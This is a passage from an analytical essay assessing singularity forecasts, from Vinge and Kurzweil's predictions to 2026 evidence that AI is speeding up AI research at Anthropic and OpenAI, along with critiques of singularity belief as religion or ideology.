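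Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent 30 years promising results within the next 30. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) kept the same window and called the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. Greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and the window has four years left. Several current forecasts fall inside it. If they prove right, Vinge will deserve a good deal of credit, because few people in 1993 would have accepted even a 25-year window.

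### What would count as success in 2029

In 2002, Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the winnings going to charity. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

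This is much harder than the tests AI has already passed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges comparing GPT-4.5 with a real person took it for the human 73 percent of the time, but each conversation lasted only five minutes.

In Kurzweil's film, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would then win their bet, but says that his own vision would still be essentially correct. It would be fairer to say that the prediction had failed, but that an error of four years on a forecast made thirty years ahead was impressive.

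Kurzweil also made a wider prediction, that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can. This needs a different test. Taken literally, the prediction fails if even one person can do something the AI cannot. Kurzweil would presumably accept a looser standard, but he and his critics would have to agree on a list of tasks and a panel of judges before 2029 for the result to mean much.

### Always twenty years away

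A single forecaster may be lucky or unlucky, so Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) studied 257 published statements about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to one year, using the midpoint when the author gave a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, often by 50 years. But 21 of the 62 supposed expert predictions (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about 20 years away is convenient for forecasters because it makes the work seem important but comes too late to embarrass them. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the rival theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end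 of the author's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, one of the paper's best-known findings. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error. The column that was supposed to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Good, Moravec and Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the author's occupation.

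| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. The difference doesn't show that the experts are more accurate. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, reports that people who volunteer a date in public tend to name one roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the cleaned set came from the first AI scientists, one circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews.

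The clustering of predictions around twenty years ahead is still suspicious, but the group that most often said "about twenty years" may turn out to have been the closest. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for researchers working on general AI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside both AI and futurism.

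### The sceptics' record

Sceptics' predictions are harder to score because they have seldom included dates. A claim that machines will never do something can be disproved but never confirmed, and a sceptic who says only that AI is overrated has made no testable prediction.

The early sceptics' predictions were more accurate than the early optimists'. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods of the time in a 1965 report that most AI researchers ignored. Muehlhauser judges his criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s, and several of his claims have proved wrong if read literally. Anyone who accepts the narrower reading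 of Dreyfus's claims should read Kurzweil's prediction about keyboards just as generously.

Later sceptics who made testable claims have often been wrong. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025.

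Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, concludes that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls a similar mistake of his own, thinking that people who devoted their careers to AI were making a bad bet.

AI researchers have also been too optimistic about some tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares outcomes with what researchers had expected in 2016. AI could write simple programs in 2021, about five years earlier than they expected. They expected it to fold laundry as well as people by around 2021, but it still could not do so after that date had passed. Software also came sooner than Kurzweil expected, and robots came later.

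Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem when nobody could predict when it would be solved. They thought its age suggested that it probably would not be solved soon. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The problem's age was a poor guide, but their main point holds, since nobody in 2012 could have named the year.

Douglas Hofstadter was a sceptic who changed his mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. In June 2022 he still called GPT-3 clueless, and published nonsense questions that it had answered as if they made sense. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought human-level AI was possible but too distant to worry about, and he now found the speed of AI progress frightening.

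The roboticist Rodney Brooks comes closest to the standard set out above. His *Predictions Scorecard* lists predictions he published on 1 January 2018, each with a date or the phrase "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. But he grades them himself, and in many he claims only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He can mark such a prediction correct if the event comes late or never happens, so a high score mainly shows that he was right to expect delays.

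### From gadgets to a singularity

Kurzweil's record is useful evidence about his method, but weaker evidence than 147 or 172 predictions would suggest. Many of the predictions depended on chips continuing to get cheaper, so they would have succeeded or failed together. Some also came true for unrelated reasons. For example, Kurzweil expected most meetings and classes to be held remotely by 2019. That did not happen, but many moved online a year later because of a pandemic.

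None of the scored predictions tests the idea of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. A person can foresee thin laptops by extending a price curve for ten years, without knowing whether such a loop will speed up or run into diminishing returns. The successful laptop prediction and the failed virtual reality prediction are therefore almost no evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

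Kurzweil's record supports his prediction for 2029 much more than his prediction for 2045. The 2029 prediction is mostly about software, where he has done best, and AI has moved towards it faster than most of his critics expected. The 2045 prediction requires people to merge with machines, which depends on surgery or nanorobots and on healthy people wanting them. His forecasts about bodies and new kinds of hardware have usually been far too early.

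## Belief in the singularity as religion, ideology or self-interest

Most of the objections so far dispute the evidence for a singularity, such as the price of computing or the returns to research. Other critics try to explain why people believe in one, describing the belief as a religion in scientific language, an ideology that suits the technology industry, or a way to raise money. Any of these explanations could be correct even if a singularity is coming, because people can believe true things for bad reasons. The explanations still matter to anyone who can't check the forecasts and has to decide whom to trust.

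### The comparison with the Rapture

Many American evangelicals expect a Rapture, in which Jesus will take believers up to heaven. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* called the singularity "the rapture for nerds". First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011) appeared the day before the preacher Harold Camping expected the Rapture to begin. It listed several parallels: each event happens at a specific moment, belief in each rests on faith, and each promises an escape from death.

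Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared belief in the singularity with religious belief in detail. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three themes in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a perfect new one, and the expectation of purified bodies to live in it. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, found the same themes in Moravec and Kurzweil, who regard the body as a limit on the mind and expect people to move their minds into machines. The table also includes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

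| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | soon | within decades | whenever people build the first ultraintelligent machine |
| Break in history | God founds a new kingdom | machines surpass people, though Kurzweil's curves stay smooth | machines leave people far behind |
| New body | glorified and angelic | robotic, later virtual | none |
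| Death | the dead rise and live forever | uploading, and simulated copies of the dead | no claim |
| Cause | God's plan | evolution and technology | machines that design machines |
| Defeat of evil | yes | no, only of the body's limits | no |
| Could people prevent it? | no | hardly, in their view | yes, by not building the machine |

The resemblance to religion is close for Moravec and Kurzweil, and Kurzweil has called his own work a "spiritual quest". Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* therefore goes too far in replying that nothing justifies comparing the singularity to religion. But Good's argument has few religious features, and a person can accept it without hoping to live forever. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, which is an apocalypse with no new kingdom afterwards. The Economist's *The Singularity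 is Nigh!* calls both the hopeful and the fearful camps cults, but a label applied to both doesn't help in deciding which of them, if either, is right.

Geraci studied the influence of these ideas, not their truth. In a survey he promoted on robotics websites, 30 percent of enthusiasts had read at least one of the books he called apocalyptic. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the subject. Geraci also points to Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. People there could treat a robot as having a spirit without expecting it to save anyone. This suggests that religious background affects how people imagine AI, though cultures also differ in many other ways.

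The charge that believers in the singularity rely on faith is partly about evidence, unlike the other parallels. When Popular Science made this charge, around 2014, it quoted the novelist Ramez Naam, who said that engineers were building only better specialised systems. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. This was a fair description then, but a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. The evidence has changed a great deal since 2014 even though the singularity resembles the Rapture as much as it did then, so the resemblance was never a measure of the evidence.

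A better sign of religious belief would be how people react when a date passes. Cole-Turner's *The Singularity and the Rapture* compares Kurzweil with the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey, who described future events in detail and expected them within a generation. When nothing happened in May 2011, Camping moved his date to October. Kurzweil's generous grading of his predictions for 2009 is somewhat similar. By contrast, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier within a year, and explained which measurements had led to the changes.

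The philosopher John Gray traced the history of these hopes in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), a book about English spiritualists and about Bolsheviks who wanted science to abolish death. Tenner (2011) wrote in a review that Gray exposes modern believers in immortality through "extremes of tainted lineage". Such a lineage does not prove that a treatment for ageing will fail, and Gray concedes in an essay on Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books that religious affinities do not by themselves invalidate Kurzweil's arguments.

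Gray makes better objections in the essay. Darwin's theory gives evolution no goal, yet Kurzweil writes that the universe has a purpose, which is to move towards greater intelligence, and presents this as science. Gray also doubts that a file copied from a brain would be the person who had died, and notes that the file would depend on computers that decay and a society that could collapse. These are good reasons to doubt that Kurzweil's future would be worth having, but they don't bear on when it would arrive, since a process without a purpose can still speed up.

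### Technological determinism

In his September 2000 essay *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". These include the ideas that people are best understood as patterns of information, that subjective experience is unimportant, and that faster hardware will bring better software. Lanier compared cybernetic totalism to Marxism because both contain "a doctrine of historical predestination". In his reply, *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is important.

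Lanier's point about software looked strong in 2000, when computers had become thousands of times faster and their programs still crashed. It now looks weak for AI, where more computing power did lead to much better software. His point about predestination does not depend on how fast AI improves. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a similar criticism of two essays about AGI, one of which divides history into named ages, with AGI as the next. This kind of story presents the decisions of particular companies and investors as the course of history, which nobody chose and nobody can reasonably oppose.

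Kurzweil is open to this criticism because he thinks computing kept to its growth curve through wars and depressions. Other forecasters are less open to it. Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development. Forecasters who leave out such conditions can also help their forecasts come true, because an investor who thinks nothing can stop a technology has a reason to fund it before competitors do.

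The science writer Adam Becker explains the singularity's appeal in "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", machines run the world economy so well that they quietly move troublesome people out of the way. Becker thinks the singularity attracts people with the same promise, that enough computing will solve political and economic problems. He also raises technical objections to Kurzweil's curves, and these have to be judged separately.

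Becker also describes a personal motive for Kurzweil's interest. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 57, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's belongings and hopes that an AI will use them, together with DNA and other people's memories, to recreate his father. Kurzweil has said that his interest began with this loss.

If grief has biased Kurzweil's forecasts, the bias should be greatest in those about death. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of 40, which did not happen. His predictions about bodies have generally done worse than those about software, and this motive may well explain some of the difference. It does little to explain other people's forecasts, since Armstrong and Sotala found no tendency for forecasters to expect AI just before their own deaths.

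### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published the best-known criticism of singularity belief as an ideology in 2024. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space. The rationalists are a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and tries to reason better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to effects on the far future.

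Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century.
2. The other movements are closely connected to transhumanism. They have many members in common, expect either utopia or extinction, and place great emphasis on IQ.
3. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have spent tens of billions of dollars on them, much of it on AI.
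4. The goal of building AGI therefore continues the eugenic tradition.
5. Nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build systems with defined uses.

There is good evidence that the seven movements have overlapping membership. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active on the Extropian mailing list, and Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, by Torres, notes that Jaan Tallinn, who funds research into threats to human survival, was an early investor in DeepMind. Torres also cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the list in the 1990s and later apologised for. The email is weak evidence about the movements as a whole because it shows only what one prominent member wrote.

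The claim that these ideologies caused the race to build AGI is harder to establish. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but considers the ideologies no less important. One could test this by looking for companies that pursue AGI without any connection to these movements, and the Chinese company DeepSeek seems to be one. But DeepSeek may have copied the goal from American companies, in which case the ideologies could have started the race without being necessary to keep it going.

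Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the people under this label share assumptions but not a creed. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and might look alike to a visitor from the Middle Ages, but whose policies nobody could predict from what they have in common. Torres's bundle includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay would cost lives. Brennan adds that effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

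Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts rather than philosophy. Anyone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. This is mostly right, because the deaths of eight billion living people would be reason enough to worry. Philosophy matters more when the risk is tiny, since a longtermist may count trillions of possible future lives that someone else may not.

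In a reply discussed in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh call Gebru and Torres's thesis a conspiracy theory and say that it ignores the progressive wing of each movement. The first charge seems unfair, because most of the links that Gebru and Torres describe are public. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own rhetoric to twentieth-century theological disputes about determinism, so if an idea's origins could discredit it, both sides would be affected.

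*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes more usefully between the general concept of AI safety and the particular version critics call TESCREAL. A person can reject the second and still want safe AI. Similarly, the argument about testing does not depend on Huxley or the history of eugenics. Developers can test a general system on only a sample of its possible uses, and that sample may miss rare and serious failures.

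### Companies that need money

Forecasts of imminent superintelligence can help a company raise money. According to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026), Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares that month. Investors would presumably have paid much less if they had expected AI to stop improving. Lanier compares AI to a god for whom people built pyramids while an elite benefited. His example is translators, whose work trains translation programs while the income goes to whoever runs the computers. Gebru and Torres add that by talking about human extinction, companies can present themselves as protectors of humanity and distract people from the harm their products already do.

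Staff at the same companies also issue warnings that could hurt sales. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It reported that many employees no longer thought their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted training to stop. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) described how OpenAI held back a new model that fell short of the company's own standards.

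A cynic could say that even a warning may be advertising, because a product too dangerous to sell sounds powerful. That is plausible for a chief executive's speech, which costs the company no money, but less so for a cancelled release. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and said he had expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them.

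### How much a motive should count

A suspect motive does not make a forecast false, but it can make it less informative. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance of superintelligence within five years, and then an insider says that it is coming. The listener should multiply the odds by

chance the insider would say so if it were true ÷ chance the insider would say so if it were false

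The table uses invented figures for four kinds of insider.

| Insider | Would say so if true | Would say so if false | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Gains by saying so | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Would say so regardless | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Loses by saying so | 40% | 5% | 67% |

Learning that a speaker has a motive should normally, at worst, return the listener's estimate to 20 percent. The estimate should fall below that only if companies talk more about superintelligence when they are failing to build it, as a company short of money might. The same calculation applies to a believer who would expect a singularity whatever happened, and to a sceptic whose reputation depends on AI failing.

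The dates given by Legg, Hassabis and Clark are mostly testimony, because outsiders cannot see how they follow from data. The AI Impacts surveys also collect opinions, but most respondents have less to gain from the answers they give. METR's report on Anthropic is partly testimony, because outside researchers wrote it but readers cannot check its main data.

Other evidence can be checked. Anyone can look up the price and speed of a chip, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof regardless of who funded it, and independent researchers can test released models on tasks of known length. The speaker's motive hardly matters for this kind of evidence. But it describes what AI can do now, and turning it into a date requires judging how long a trend will last, which a motive can still distort.

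### Public opinion in 2026

Most Americans have no financial stake in these forecasts and no connection with transhumanism, but many are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These respondents did not necessarily expect extinction, since somebody who put the risk at 2 percent could sensibly answer "somewhat concerned".

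Attitudes to AI differ between countries, but not quite as Geraci's comparison with Japan would suggest. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Latin America is mostly Christian, so a Christian background alone does not seem to predict how people feel about AI.

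Anthropic compared its own staff with the public in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the employees who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Staff may know more, because they see models before release. Many also own shares, and people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply for a job at an AI company. The surveys can't separate these explanations.

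## How one could tell that a singularity had begun

Several well-known people in technology say that a singularity has already started. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects later statements. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", and Altman agreed on a podcast in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Demis Hassabis spoke more cautiously of being "in the foothills of the singularity". On 17 October Jack Clark told an audience of economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun.

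### What the speakers meant

Altman uses the language of the event horizon in his essay but does not treat the future as unpredictable. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do useful work in 2027, and he described the singularity as happening bit by bit. His evidence was that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with AI, and that AI was starting to help build better AI. He therefore meant accelerating change, and perhaps the early part of an intelligence explosion. In the July remark that Kahn quotes, he calls the singularity "incredible, hugely positive" but gives no evidence for it. Musk's sentence can't be tested because it includes neither a definition nor evidence.

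The Collisons, who admitted that the word "singularity" is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", used business data to argue that economic change was accelerating. From January, sign-ups to Stripe were 50 percent higher than a year earlier, and the number of companies using its service to incorporate more than doubled. The median new customer of 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

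Hassabis presumably used "foothills" to mean that present progress leads to a singularity, not that one has arrived. In October he still expected AI with the full range of human abilities to be two or three years away.

Clark (2026) makes the fullest case, in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*. He defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He quotes Vinge and called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", but he spent it telling his audience what to expect, so he too meant accelerating change. As evidence, he cites the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produce, new mathematics, drugs that AI helped to design, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment.

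### A test for each meaning

If "singularity" means accelerating change, the rate of progress has to rise. A score that climbs 14 points every year is improving quickly, but it accelerates only if the yearly gain grows, for example to 20 points and then 30.

If "singularity" means an event horizon, forecasts should fail more and more often, even after forecasters have allowed for earlier surprises. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives ranges for ten quantities and is 90 percent sure of each range. About one outcome should fall outside its range, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that four or more do is 1.3 percent. The direction of the misses also matters, because a forecaster whose dates are always too late can correct this by moving them earlier, whereas no such correction would work beyond a true horizon.

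An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, and the better AI that results to speed it up further. A company that gives its researchers a very useful tool might double its pace of research once and then stay at the new pace. A single doubling could therefore occur whether the feedback loop goes on to accelerate or dies out.

### Whether progress has sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, which is about four months of progress at that pace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. Fable's score was above the earlier trend, but two models from the same month are little evidence that the pace has changed lastingly.

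An earlier acceleration is better established. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability, and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures had accelerated: the index itself, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, seem to have caused the acceleration. This meets the test for accelerating change, but it is not evidence of a feedback loop, because human researchers could have developed reasoning models without much help from AI.

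Growth in the time horizon has accelerated most. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old seven-month doubling time. But some of this acceleration may be a statistical artefact. Understanding AI points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, and without enough tasks that a model fails, nobody can tell how far its ability extends.

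The strongest evidence for a recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the 11-week study that led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

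Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Another possible explanation was increased spending. When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in the spring, Benjamin Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the apparent jump might come from one unusually large increase in training computation, which the company could not keep repeating. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration since October 2025. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noah Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, object that each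 unit of progress still costs more than the last. Both claims can be true, because spending may have grown at its old rate while progress sped up, and progress could still slow if spending stopped growing.

Clark's claim is about science as a whole, and mathematics is his best example. Li and colleagues recount that in September OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that a smooth force can make the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, break down in finite time. In October it released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 groups of problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

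These results are extraordinary, but they do not establish a rate of progress. OpenAI released hundreds of them on one day, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to understand them. Clark mentions that for half a century countries have employed more researchers while productivity per researcher fell. The natural test of his claim is whether that decline has reversed across science, which his mathematical examples and drug candidates do not measure.

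### AI doing AI research

Much of the published evidence about AI research measures activity, or how much AI systems do, rather than how much faster the research advances. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OraCore's *Anthropic’s own data says AI is already building AI* adds that by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code. OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every human workday in mid-August, which Li and colleagues cite as an example of activity.

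In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeed. The table lists these figures beside METR's findings. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the staff estimate, which comes from interviews and informal polls.

| Measurement | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times the 2024 amount | activity |
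| Merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% | activity |
| Agent running time at OpenAI | 3.1 days per human workday | activity |
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours that OpenAI's agents completed unaided | 46% in October, 23% in March | ability |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own speed-up | about 12-fold | impressions |
| Growth of Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | rate of progress |

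Anthropic warns that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If programming took half of a researcher's week and AI made it eight times as fast, a week's work would still take 56 percent of a week, making the researcher only 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026), of METR, found a more than twofold gain in each of several standard economic models. Kwa's calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when a machine writes most of it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

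OpenAI's success rates are better evidence of what agents can do alone. They vary widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The average also depends on which tasks researchers hand over, so it will rise if they learn to pick tasks that suit the agents, even if the agents have not improved. Even if agents instantly finished 46 percent of all the work, research would go at most 1.9 times as fast.

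Experiments would be better evidence than any of these figures, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) repeated its trial of programmers, who had been 19 percent slower with the AI tools of early 2025. With newer tools, returning participants needed 18 percent less time and new recruits 4 percent less, but both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI. According to The Decoder, METR would find a controlled comparison of the same researchers with and without AI extremely informative.

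For now, METR's main evidence is the index, together with data that Anthropic removed from the public report. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, and if Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, the rate would be about 1.2 without AI's help. People still direct the research, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

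This is good, though uncertain, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one company, but it does not yet establish a loop that keeps accelerating. For that, METR would have to find that the speed-up grows with successive models, say from 1.9 to 2.5 and then to 3.5, without extra growth in staff or computing. Anthropic's staff reported a gain twice as large in October as a few months earlier, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects a loop because AI research, like the mathematics at which AI suddenly became so good, has answers that a machine can check and many simple ideas left to combine. The comparison is reasonable for small experiments but weaker for large training runs, because checking a proof takes far less computing than training a leading model.

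Thresholds that a company sets in advance are useful here because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. Anthropic has one for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

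### Whether forecasts are failing

METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, well below 1.9. Superforecasters made a similar mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad. All of these forecasts underestimated progress, however, and people who had expected faster progress were less surprised. Mowshowitz, for example, barely changed his forecast when METR's report appeared.

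Mathematics better supports the idea of a horizon beyond which people cannot predict, but only for the details. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and that the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. Probably nobody could have predicted which ones. But, as with Deep Blue's victory, a person could have predicted that the model would solve some famous problems.

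METR itself also forecast no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data for the following 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. This suggests that forecasting was difficult, but forecasters who can still name the likely bottlenecks have not yet passed the point where forecasting becomes impossible.

### Signs in the economy

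The economist William Nordhaus proposed economy-wide tests for a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily cheap computing can replace other inputs to production. If companies can use computers and software instead of workers, they buy more computing as its price falls, and growth accelerates because factories can produce machines much faster than a population can grow. If companies can't make that substitution, the work that still needs people limits growth across the whole economy.

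Before a singularity, productivity growth should rise, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital. Computers and software should make up more of all capital, and information products should take a growing share of consumer spending. Nordhaus tested for such signs, and most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but at that pace they would have taken roughly a century to reach the levels his model requires. *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (2018) adds that productivity had long been weak and that unemployment showed no systematic rise.

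His data predate today's AI. In 2024 output per hour in American businesses grew by a little under 3 percent, faster than in most years of the previous two decades. That is about the average Gordon found for 1920 to 1970, so it would fit an ordinary boom, and it came before agents took over much of programming. Stripe's figures are more recent but harder to interpret. Kahn cites an analysis by the Nasdaq Economic Institute in which the number of one-person firms had risen by 20 percent since 2025 while the number of larger new firms stayed about the same. If some of the new owners left jobs where they did similar work, their companies would have added little to total output.

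John Quiggin, another economist, doubts that a singularity is near. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power", and reprints an argument he first made in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005). The argument concerns the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is e, spending on computing is proportional to price^(1 − e). The table starts from spending of 1 and keeps e constant.

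| Elasticity | Spending after the price halves | Spending after ten halvings |
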